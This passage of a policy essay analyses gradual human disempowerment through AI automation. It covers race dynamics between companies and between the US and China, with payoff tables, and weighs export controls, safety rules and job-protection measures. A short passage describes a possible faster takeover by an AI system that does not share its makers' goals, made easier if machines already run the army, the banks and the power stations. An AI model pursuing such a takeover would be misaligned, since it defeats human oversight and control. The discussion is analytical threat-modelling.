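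Duvenaud expects groups in a society like that to turn against each other. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success usually takes nothing from them. If they all live on a fixed pot of public money, more for one group means less for the rest, so each group has a reason to want the others to have less say. He concedes that the groups could also campaign together for a larger pot.

If 40 per cent of adults lost their jobs, they would have enough votes that a party promising to support them could win elections. Duvenaud thinks politicians would make such promises and then find that they could not slow automation because of competition with other countries. He also thinks a state could not survive if 30 or 40 per cent of its people had all day to block roads, so it would restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out the tension that people would then lose their political power because they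 had become so good at using it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which history gives little reason to expect. He argues that people organise when they see a threat, and that the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict well before the technology arrives. He is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses what would speed the process up much more than what would slow it down. But opposition doesn't always succeed, and it would have the best chance while governments still needed human police and soldiers. Its success would therefore depend heavily on whether mass unemployment comes before or after governments can automate their security forces.

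People might also lose their majority if robots could vote. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and eventually outnumber people among voters as well as consumers. But somebody would first have to give robots the vote, and people could refuse while they still controlled the legislature.

People might keep their influence if everybody had an AI adviser that reliably did what its user wanted. If people were about to lose their influence, their advisers could warn them and suggest what to do. But a warning would not end the competition that pushes people to automate. A factory owner's adviser might explain that automation was weakening everyone's position and still recommend it, because the factory would otherwise go bankrupt. Advisers could help people negotiate an agreement to slow down, but it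 would have to cover nearly all the competitors.

Most AI would probably also work for companies and governments, whose interests differ from those of the people inside them. Still, a billionaire or a president with an excellent and loyal AI adviser seems unlikely to give away all their power by accident. Good advisers therefore make it less likely that everybody loses control, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, but they do much less to prevent the concentration of power that Drago and Laine fear.

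Finally, a faster takeover could happen before this slow process is complete. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose some of their influence, and then a much faster takeover follows, either by an AI system that does not share its makers' goals or in some other way. That would make research on controlling AI systems more urgent than work on gradual disempowerment. But gradual disempowerment would still matter, because a takeover would be easier if machines already ran the army, the banks and the power stations.

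It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the slow process alone. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, and he worries about both sudden and gradual causes. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling in the 2030s. These are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so they deserve less trust than the forecasts of a war over Taiwan.

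### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Giving decisions to a machine would not be enough if people could still overrule it, change its goals or replace it.

Losing the skills to govern could prevent people from regaining political power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which each decision made without people leaves institutions less able to judge the next one. People still vote, but eventually nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge the machines' decisions. This would make recovery slow and expensive, but perhaps not impossible. A country where nobody remembered how to run the tax office could train people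 again if its government wanted to.

A loss of political power looks harder to reverse if security forces are automated. If a government had the obedient drones that Amodei fears, and machines also ran the trains, neither a mutiny nor a strike could bring it down. Whoever controlled the machines could also stop people from retraining, organising or building alternatives. If nobody controlled the machines, people could not regain power by persuading or overthrowing a ruler.

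Competition between countries could prevent people from regaining influence even where they still had the formal power to do so. If a government put people back in charge of its factories and armed forces, these might become slower than those of its rivals. Unless the rivals agreed to do the same, the government would have to choose between its citizens' influence and its own security.

People might not notice when it became too late to regain control. Duvenaud expects the early stages to feel good for most people, with cheap goods, excellent services and perhaps a long period of living in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but extinction only after 10 to 20 years, because robots are harder to build than software.

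Income and life expectancy would therefore be poor warning signs. Better tests would be whether a parliament could double the tax on AI companies against their wishes, and whether the country could get through a month with those companies' systems switched off. If neither were possible, elections might continue for decades without giving people much control.

### Countries with no AI industry

The accounts also imply different answers about how many people would lose. In Critch and Krueger's scenarios and those of Kulveit and colleagues, nearly everybody eventually loses, including the owners. Drago and Laine expect the vast majority to lose while a small group gains. About four in five people live outside the United States and China, most of them in countries without a leading AI company, and they could lose their influence without ever having had a say in how AI is built or used.

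Suppose a country's call centres earn $10 billion a year from foreign clients and pay $2 billion of that in tax. If the clients switch to an American AI service, the workers lose their wages and their government loses the tax revenue it would need to support them. The American government can tax the AI company, but it has little reason to send the money abroad. The former call-centre workers could not easily move to America either, because rich countries admit immigrants largely for the work they do. Drago and Laine think the world could come to resemble a caste system based on country of birth.

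Some of these countries would have other things to sell, such as minerals, energy or land for data centres. That might give their governments some bargaining power, but it would not necessarily help their people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, and in 2024 nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Decades of conflict and misrule explain much of that poverty, and higher demand for minerals would not end either. A country that sold minerals to foreign AI companies could suffer from the resource curse while its people lost their jobs to AI.

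A country could instead limit automation, and its government would still need its people, but its economy would grow more slowly and its army would be weaker. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries do this, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. Citizens of the countries that limited automation might keep control of their own governments but still have to accept terms set by the more powerful countries.

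## How rivalry changes automation and automation changes rivalry

A government that fears a foreign rival has an extra reason to automate, whatever automation does to its own people. In the past, the same fear often helped people, because to survive a major war a state needed many of them to fight and make weapons, and it had to give them some reason to do so.

Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that as states replaced mercenaries with conscripts from the late 18th century, elites took less from the population, provided more public goods and tried to create a shared national identity so that people would be willing to fight. The abstract of their paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017).

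### Mass armies and the vote

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that railways did more than patriotism to make mass armies possible. Before railways, armies lived off the farmland they marched through. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put, and an army of millions would have starved much sooner. France was the first country to use railways heavily in a war, in Italy in 1859. Once trains could deliver food and ammunition, a state could put a tenth of its population in uniform.

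The paper uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average wartime army nearly doubled from the 17th century to the 18th, almost tripled by the 19th, and was 5.7 times larger again in the 20th. Armies grew sharply after 1859 and shrank after 1970, around the time countries were developing cruise missiles. There was no significant jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars treat as the start of mass warfare. Countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer.

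The evidence that railways led to larger armies is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Governments that expected a war mostly took control of existing lines and seldom laid more track, which makes it less likely that states built railways to supply the large armies they wanted. Onorato and colleagues have no similar check for missiles.

Mass armies seem to have changed politics too. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking the mass wars of the 20th century to more progressive taxes and a steep fall in the richest people's share of income. A few countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. But a state can reward its soldiers without giving them a real vote. China's People's Liberation Army fought in the 1940s after land reform had abolished landlords' privileges, and free elections did not follow.

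Spain, South Korea, Poland and dozens of other countries became democracies in the three decades after 1970, even though governments needed fewer soldiers. The need for soldiers therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why democracy lasts. Governments still needed taxpayers and skilled workers in those years, which may have been enough to sustain it. No country has yet had an army and an economy that can both do without most people, so the effect on democracy is unknown.

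### What competition rewards

"Anarchy as Architect", by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), is about how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. Anarchy here means that no authority stands above states to protect the weak ones, so a state that organises itself badly for war and production may lose to one that organises itself well. Technology affects which kind of organisation works best. A king who refused to teach his peasants to read in 1900 would have had worse gunners and mechanics, whereas a president in 2040 might be able to close the schools and spend the money on drones without weakening the military.

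Competition has favoured some kinds of state before. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explains that sovereign territorial states could standardise things like weights and measures. This made their economies more efficient and increased their capacity for war, giving them an advantage over societies organised in other ways. Their subjects happened to benefit from some of these changes, but the changes would have given states an advantage even if they had not.

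Garfinkel suggested in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) that automation could weaken elites' reasons to accept democracy. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel ranks the automation of labour among the greatest threats to democracies. A forum post, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, makes the military argument that modern weapons cost so much that only states with broad public support have been able to afford enough of them. It argues that cheap, mass-produced smart weapons might remove the need for that support.

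Education and training could decline before machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, and companies have less reason to train them. Having fewer trained workers makes machines more attractive, so the expectation becomes more likely to come true. A government racing a rival might reason the same way when choosing between universities and data centres.

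There are several historical reasons to doubt that rivalry has such a predictable effect:

- *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that international competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. It also argues that leaders try to maximise their resources however much competition they face from abroad. If so, peace with China would not stop an American government from replacing people with machines.
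- The theory comes largely from Europe. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, notes that states elsewhere developed much faster, under heavy outside pressure and in very different economic and military conditions.
- Governments do not all respond to a threat in the same way. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies after 1945 responded to military pressure by cutting taxes at first and moving spending towards social programmes. Autocracies with strong allies took as much as they could in taxes but failed to build lasting tax systems.

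Machines have sometimes helped democracy. Landowners have often opposed democracy because they wanted to control the people who worked their fields. *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) suggests that farm machinery reduced this need for control and so reduced the landowners' opposition. This case is encouraging, but many displaced farm workers could move to towns where factories needed them, and economically obsolete people would have no such jobs to move to.

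Automated armies may also take longer to develop than people expect. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in orderly conditions, which war may not provide, and that the uncertainty of military competition has tended to frustrate ambitious plans for automation. A warehouse has fixed shelves and reliable electricity, whereas in war an enemy will try to jam a drone's signals and deceive its cameras. If armies keep needing many people, the public will keep some of its leverage for longer.

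Rivalry probably speeds up automation in general. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two centuries, countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states, because each wanted to avoid being vulnerable to the others. China's rise has made power less concentrated than it was in the 1990s, so America and China should both be adopting AI faster than they would if America had no serious rival. Hendrycks and colleagues add that automated labour could become the source of a country's economic competitiveness, which would give each government another reason to hurry.

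### How companies automate too much

Companies put similar pressure on one another without encouragement from governments. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to explain how this pressure could lead companies to automate more than is good even for their own profits. People who lose their jobs spend less, but the company that dismissed them keeps all the savings from automation, while most of the lost sales fall on its competitors.

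In an example based on the model's sample values, seven companies sell in the same market. Each task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost wage, through a new job or benefits, and loses the other $70. Workers spend half their income in this market, so the seven companies together lose $35 in sales. The company that automated the task bears only $5 of that loss, because the seven share it equally.

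Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A company gains by automating a task as long as the $70 saving is more than this cost plus its own $5 in lost sales. It therefore stops when the cost reaches $65, having automated 65 per cent of its tasks. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35 per cent.

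In general:

share automated when each company decides alone = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share automated when they decide together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the total sales lost, N is the number of companies, and k is the cost of fitting AI to the hardest task. With very many companies, each ignores almost all the lost sales and automates 70 per cent of its tasks, twice the share that would be best for the companies as a group.

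With 35 per cent of tasks automated, each company's profit is about $6.10 per task higher than with no automation. That gain falls to about $1.60 at 65 per cent and disappears at 70 per cent. Workers' total income falls by about a quarter if the companies cooperate and by nearly half if they don't.

Each company does best by automating 65 per cent of its work whatever the others do, so understanding the problem does not solve it. A partial agreement would not solve it either. If six of the seven companies agreed to act together, they would settle on 40 per cent, but any member could raise its own profit by quietly going back to 65. The others would struggle to notice, because they cannot see how much of a competitor's work machines do. Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. If machines also produce more per task, each company automates further to win customers from the others, but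 they cannot all gain customers from one another.

The trap depends on the loss of workers' spending, which other spending could partly replace. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in this market, and the problem shrinks if they do. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, the problem reverses and companies automate too little. Governments could also support spending, as they do in recessions. The model measures income in money, so it leaves out some of the benefit when AI makes goods cheaper.

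Still, the danger is plausible. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American output, and most consumers get their money from work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which would require more workers to be displaced, and faster, than has happened so far. Their model is a reason to watch for that combination, but it does not show that companies are already automating too much.

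### The same problem between two states

A government could slow automation by its own companies, for example by taxing it. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad. Each government's best choice therefore depends on what the other does.

Imagine that America and China can each automate slowly or fast. Automating fast brings extra growth worth 2 points but does 5 points of harm through lost jobs and lost public influence, so it costs a country 3 on balance. If only one country automates fast, it gains 6 points of power and the other loses 6. The numbers are invented, but they produce a familiar problem:

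| | China automates slowly | China automates fast |
|---|---|---|
| **America automates slowly** | Both get 0 | America gets −6, China gets 3 |
| **America automates fast** | America gets 3, China gets −6 | Both get −3 |

If China automates slowly, America's payoff is 3 if it automates fast and 0 if it automates slowly. If China automates fast, America's payoff is −3 if it automates fast and −6 if it automates slowly. America therefore does better by automating fast, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both automate fast and get −3, when both could have had 0 by automating slowly.

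Both sides go too fast in this game whenever the power at stake is worth more to them than the damage they do to themselves by hurrying. If that power were worth only 2 points, a country that went fast alone would get −1, and both would go slowly without any agreement. Leaders who exaggerate the value of an AI lead could therefore start a race that a more accurate estimate would have prevented.

The harm at home also has to matter to whoever decides. A government that cared about only a fifth of it would count 1 point of harm against 2 points of growth, and would automate fast even without a rival. The two risks could therefore make each other worse, because rivalry speeds up automation, which makes governments less dependent on their people and gives them less reason to hold back.

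Now suppose that both countries agree to automate slowly and let inspectors in. The inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to speed up as well. A cheat gets −3 if caught and 3 if not, so cheating brings an average of −1.8:

(0.8 × −3) + (0.2 × 3) = −1.8

Keeping the agreement brings 0, so cheating no longer has an advantage. In this game, inspections are enough if they catch more than half of cheating. If getting caught also brought sanctions that took away 3 points, catching just over a third would be enough.

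Inspections also make it less dangerous to trust the other side. If China cheated while America kept the agreement, America would get −3 when inspectors caught the cheating and −6 when they missed it, an average of −3.6. That is only slightly worse than the −3 it would get from the race.

In some ways, America and China could agree to limit automation more easily than seven companies could. Fewer parties would have to agree, and the two states will still have to deal with each other in ten years, so each can punish cheating later. But automation is hard to inspect across borders. Chinese inspectors cannot demand an Ohio company's payroll records as an American tax office can. Data centres, robot factories and autonomous weapons would be easier to count, but limiting them would only loosely control the automation of ordinary jobs. Other countries could also automate faster while America and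 China held back.

The table may overstate how much each country has to automate to keep up. A government could protect the jobs of truck drivers and teachers while automating its weapons and chip factories. It would give up some growth, which would eventually leave less money for defence, but a few years of slower growth might be tolerable.

On the other hand, the table leaves out risks that a race imposes on everyone. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives an example from the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The United States had started the project partly because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, yet it went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered.

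### Jobs lost to imports and robots

Automation could also make the rivalry more bitter if people who lose their jobs to machines blame China. Some of that blame would be fair. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and found that places whose industries faced more competition from Chinese imports lost more manufacturing jobs.

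The places that lost jobs might have been declining for other reasons, so to separate out China's effect, Autor and his colleagues looked at the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which problems in America could not easily explain. They concluded that Chinese imports caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment, or around 1.5 million jobs. In a later paper, they and other colleagues estimated a loss of 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, a higher figure because it included jobs at suppliers and other local businesses.

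In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied a similar method to the same local labour markets and years. They used the spread of robots in European industries to separate the technology's effect from that of local conditions. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Nationally, that amounted to about 400,000 lost jobs.

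On these estimates, Chinese imports eliminated nearly four times as many American jobs as robots did between 1990 and 2007. But the import figure of 1.5 million includes only manufacturing jobs, while the robot figure includes all kinds of jobs but only the effects of industrial robots, not software or other machines. Both methods compare places with one another, so they can miss effects on the whole country, such as cheaper goods.

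An American who lost a factory job in 2005 had good reason to suspect imports. But the estimates that support that suspicion are little help in predicting what will cause job losses in 2030, because AI can do office work that factories in China never competed for.

### Who gets the blame

People may keep blaming foreigners for job losses even if automation becomes the larger cause. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) found, using a national survey from the 2016 American election, that workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and want limits on immigration, even after she allowed for the usual explanations of those views. The survey suggests, but cannot prove, that automation caused these opinions. Wu's survey experiment, *Restrict Foreigners, Not Robots*, tested the reaction more directly. It found that responses to the threat of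 automation differed by party, and that some people favoured restrictions on foreigners, which would not stop automation.

American policy is similarly inconsistent. A commentary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares AI to China because both supply things cheaply and put people out of work. The United States puts tariffs on Chinese goods to protect jobs, but according to the commentary there is no chance of an American tariff on AI, because Americans think AI makes their businesses more competitive. Another likely reason is that American companies and shareholders profit from AI and can lobby for it. Displaced workers may also find it easier to get politicians to act against China than against an employer in their own state.

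Blaming China for lost jobs would make it harder for the United States and China to agree to automate more slowly. Voters who thought China had taken their jobs would probably oppose such an agreement, even though it might protect them better than a tariff would. A president could win more votes by promising to beat China, which would speed up automation and put more people out of work.

Americans seem increasingly to see AI as a problem in its own right. Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, reports that voters in ten states considered 40 local measures to restrict data centres in the November midterm elections, and that 30 of the measures won more than 70 per cent of the vote. He also cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. But people object to data centres for many reasons,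 including their use of water and electricity. The votes show that AI is unpopular, but they are weaker evidence of whom people would blame for losing a job.

Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that China's dominance of manufacturing and the rise of AI could together cause massive economic strains. They could compound each other if each eliminates jobs that people displaced by the other would have moved into. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 factory workers and 1,000 office workers, some factory workers could retrain for office jobs if imports closed the factory, and some office workers could look for work at the factory or its suppliers if AI replaced them. But if both happened within a few years, 2,000 people would be competing for jobs in shops, restaurants and care homes, and wages there would probably fall.

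The two shocks could also combine. A Chinese factory that uses more robots can sell its goods for less, which puts more pressure on American factories. If an American loses a job to that factory, Chinese competition and automation both contributed, and it would be unclear which was more responsible.

### Whether a large workforce would still help China

The two fears also partly contradict each other, as the economist Kenneth Rogoff pointed out in *Will China Really Supplant US Economic Hegemony?* (Project Syndicate, 2018). Many economists who thought China's huge workforce would make it the leading power also worried that robots and AI would take most jobs. But if machines do the work, having four times as many people as America is no great advantage. Rogoff suggested that China's population might even become a handicap, because the government would have to look after all those people while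 restricting what they could read online. He thought rapid ageing would make this harder still.

Suppose human work has become worthless, and machines produce 20 units of output a year in each country. It costs 1 unit to support America's population and 4 to support China's, which leaves America 19 units for weapons and investment and China 16. In this case Rogoff is right, and China's larger population makes it slightly weaker.

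But China may have more machines. If it had twice as many as America, it would produce 40 units and have 36 left after supporting its people, nearly double America's 19. Americans would still be richer on average, because their country would produce twice as much per person. But military power depends more on what is left over than on output per person.

China already has a large lead in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, counted about 295,000 new robots in China in 2024, or 54 per cent of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Cheap labour helped China gain this lead by building many of the factories that now buy robots. Ageing may be less of a handicap than Rogoff thought, because robots can fill jobs that a shrinking workforce leaves empty, although the government would still have to pay for pensions.

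A lead in today's robots does not guarantee a lead in machines that can do nearly everything. Most industrial robots repeat a few tasks, such as welding or lifting, in carefully arranged factories. More capable robots would need advanced chips and AI models, and America is ahead in both. If America kept most of the computing power and could build or buy enough robots, Rogoff's conclusion could still be right.

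Economic obsolescence would therefore remove one reason to expect Chinese dominance, China's workforce, but not the others. Someone who fears both risks cannot consistently treat that workforce as a lasting source of power. The case for fearing Chinese power would then depend on how many factories, robots and chips China had, and on how much of their output its government could spend on competing with America.

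## What American policies against one risk do to the other

President Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), aims mainly for global dominance in AI. Its main measures for workers are to have the Labor Department study how AI affects jobs and help pay for rapid retraining of people who lose theirs. Vice President J.D. Vance had taken a similar position at a summit in Paris that February, warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He also predicted that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them. If he is right, the government doesn't have to choose between AI dominance and protecting workers, so his priorities depend on a forecast about jobs as well as on a fear of China.

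Treasury Secretary Bessent went further, saying that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. Taken literally, this would rule out a law that saved a million jobs if the law shortened the American lead by a day. Bessent may have been exaggerating, but an official who talks this way avoids saying how much of the lead he would give up, and for what.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, puts jobs first. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and other automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff used ChatGPT to produce the estimate, so it deserves little weight. Sanders wants a tax on robots and a 32-hour work week, and in December 2025 he called for a pause in building data centres.

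Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, worries about both risks. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China. In November he and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large employers report the jobs they cut because of AI. Those two bills hardly conflict, but other policies do, often not where politicians look for a conflict.

### Chips and data centres

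Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes what export controls achieve, using Institute for Progress projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if American companies could sell China good chips openly. The agency responsible for stopping the smuggling has about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

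Export controls also affect jobs, because chips that America does not sell to China can be used elsewhere. Suppose the world's factories make 100 advanced chips, and America and China take them all. If the controls raise America's share from twice China's to ten times China's, America's chips increase from 67 to 91 and China's fall from 33 to 9. American employers then have 36 per cent more machine labour to rent, which should make it cheaper, while Chinese employers have less than a third of what they would have had. So the controls probably speed up displacement a little in America and slow it down in China. This assumes that factories cannot simply make more chips and that China cannot make its own, and both assumptions will weaken with time.

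Several people argue that the controls will backfire. Some say that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers. Alexander replies that China has always used foreign technology while developing its own, and would do so again. Another argument is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient, but he finds no good evidence that their models need less computing power than American ones. He also dismisses as too clever the idea of keeping America's lead small to avoid panicking Beijing. This is less convincing, because a country that expects to fall far behind has a reason to act early. The controls may also make a war over Taiwan less damaging to China. If Chinese companies already cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips, they lose less than American companies do when the factories stop.

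Building data centres faster directly adds to American computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one and calls it an advantage in manpower, because nine times the computing power can run roughly nine times as many AI workers. Those workers can serve the military as analysts and drone pilots, but they can also compete with American paralegals for work.

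The Institute for Progress uses a rule of thumb that each doubling of computing power is worth about three months of lead. Doubling America's computing power would therefore help against China, but not transform a contest in which America is already far ahead. The effect on jobs could be larger. Scarce computing power keeps wages up, as in the lesson-plan example, so subsidising data centres makes the main substitute for human work cheaper.

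Even so, Sanders's pause on building data centres would not be a good way to protect jobs. Companies could rent computers abroad, and delaying construction would not settle who later gets the income from machines. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. He wants AI companies to pay for any rise in electricity prices, which would be fair to people living nearby but would not help anyone who lost a job.

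### What safety rules cost

Alexander mainly wanted to work out how far safety regulation would hold America back. In 2025, he looked at California's and New York's AI safety bills, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help somebody attack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

He first estimates the cost of the tests. Two non-profit organisations, METR and Apollo Research, do similar work on budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a big company. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested allowing 1 per cent of training costs. He adds another 1 per cent for the rules that safety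 campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, and safety rules raised the cost by 2 per cent, it could still train one 9.8 times as large:

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

If each doubling of America's computing power relative to China's adds three months to its lead, that 2 per cent amounts to about three days. If open chip sales cut the ratio from ten to two, and it stayed there, America would lose more than seven months of its lead. Some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have nevertheless favoured selling chips. Astral Codex Ten concludes that safety rules could help America in the race, because they push companies to protect their models from Chinese spies.

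The estimate is good for the rules it covers. Its most important number comes from a few conversations, but even if that number were ten times too low, the loss would be about a month. The bigger problem is that proposals have since become more demanding. Amodei now wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. If AI did most of the research, the wait could cause a delay of weeks or months with each new model.

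The estimate does not carry over to rules that slow job loss. A safety test is a cost to a handful of rich companies each time they train a model. A rule that slows job loss has to change what millions of employers do with models that already exist. This is the part of the contest that Alexander thinks China could win, since it is good at putting technology into factories and, in his view, can override worries about jobs. (How far Beijing really does so is a separate question.)

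His example of a rule that could hurt is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to check the AI for discrimination every year, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. A large bank can pay lawyers to deal with this, while a small clinic might decide not to use AI at all.

If AI would otherwise raise American output by 3 per cent a year, a law to protect jobs that halved the gain would cost $450 billion in the first year, in an economy of about $30 trillion. A safety rule that cost 2 per cent of a $50 billion training run would cost $1 billion. The job law would cost hundreds of times as much, though it would also keep people in work, which the safety rule is not meant to do.

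Most of that $450 billion would not directly affect the rivalry with China, however. If hospitals and law firms automated slowly, America would have fewer cheap medical scans and legal contracts, but about as many missiles. A government could exempt defence, chip-making and the industries that compete for exports from the regulation. It would still collect less tax, and a law with many exemptions would attract lobbyists. So regulation to protect jobs could weaken America against China, but a narrow law would weaken it much less than a general one.

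### Blocking state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examines how Congress dealt with earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. Congress usually overrode state laws to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national market, to keep one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. It seldom did so without putting a federal rule in their place, so the 2025 ban would have been unusual in overriding state laws without replacing them.

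Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, offered a compromise in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and the rules their models are meant to follow. In return, states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. People could still sue over harm under existing law.

That protection would do nothing for most people who lose work to AI. Courts compensate people who have been wronged, and an employer who replaces workers with a cheaper machine usually hasn't wronged them. If a federal law also stopped states from regulating how employers use AI, displaced workers would depend on Congress, which can take years to act. Blocking state laws would help little against China if those laws were like California's, and more if they were like Colorado's.

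Some policies are easier for states to try than others, though. If Ohio taxed automation and Indiana did not, employers could move across the border, just as they could move between countries. Ohio could run a wage insurance scheme without driving anyone away, although raising the money for it might.

### Whether deregulation defeats itself

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that removing safety rules would fail even as a way to beat China. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks its supporters are wrong to believe that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that a faster country is safer.

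Abiri disputes the first promise by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Scores on easy benchmarks exaggerate how far China has caught up, and its models have stayed roughly seven months behind. But his argument does not require the lead to vanish, because if China can copy most of what America does within a year, a few weeks gained by skipping tests will not last long.

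On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Some rules do work this way. But those standards created demand for cleaner cars, and it is hard to see what product a rule against dismissing accountants would create demand for. The studies of environmental regulation that he cites generally find small effects on competitiveness, which would better support a claim that good rules do little economic harm than a claim that they make a country faster.

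His case on the third is the most persuasive. Without safety rules, it is easier for hostile governments to spread propaganda, terrorists to design biological weapons, and companies to release systems that nobody can control. These could hurt Americans even if an American company built the model. A safety rule that prevents such a disaster is therefore worth having whatever China does.

The usual objection is that America cannot make itself safer by restraining its own AI development while China carries on. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. The objection is strong when restraint causes a long delay. If a rule delays development by three days and prevents a serious accident, America gains by adopting it alone. With a year's delay, America might gain only if China did the same.

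The title of Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* suggests a trap in which each country deregulates because the other does, but his evidence suggests that safety rules are a small enough burden for one country to adopt alone. The trap may better describe job protection. Slowing automation across a whole economy reduces output and possibly national power, so a government has more reason to wait for others to join in. The paper is about security and offers little help with that problem.

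### Taxes, insurance and income

Amodei's June essay is the most detailed attempt by an AI executive to deal with both risks. It combines tighter export controls with measures for workers: wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. He suggests paying for this by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published separate frameworks for regulating models and for dealing with job losses, and said it was prepared to back the second with significant funding, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

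These measures affect automation in very different ways. In the earlier example, seven competing companies could replace $100 of human work with $30 of machine work. Each automated 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would have been best for the group. A $30 tax on each automated task would reduce the share to 35 per cent. Paying employers $30 for each task still done by a person would have the same effect, because either measure lowers the saving from automation from $70 to $40 per task.

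The tax on machine work raises money, but it also raises American companies' costs. An American exporter would pay $60 for work that costs an untaxed Chinese competitor $30. America could reduce this gap by taxing imports made by machines and refunding the tax on exports, but customs officers would struggle to tell how much of a shirt or a piece of software was made by machines. The tax would do less harm in services that people have to buy locally.

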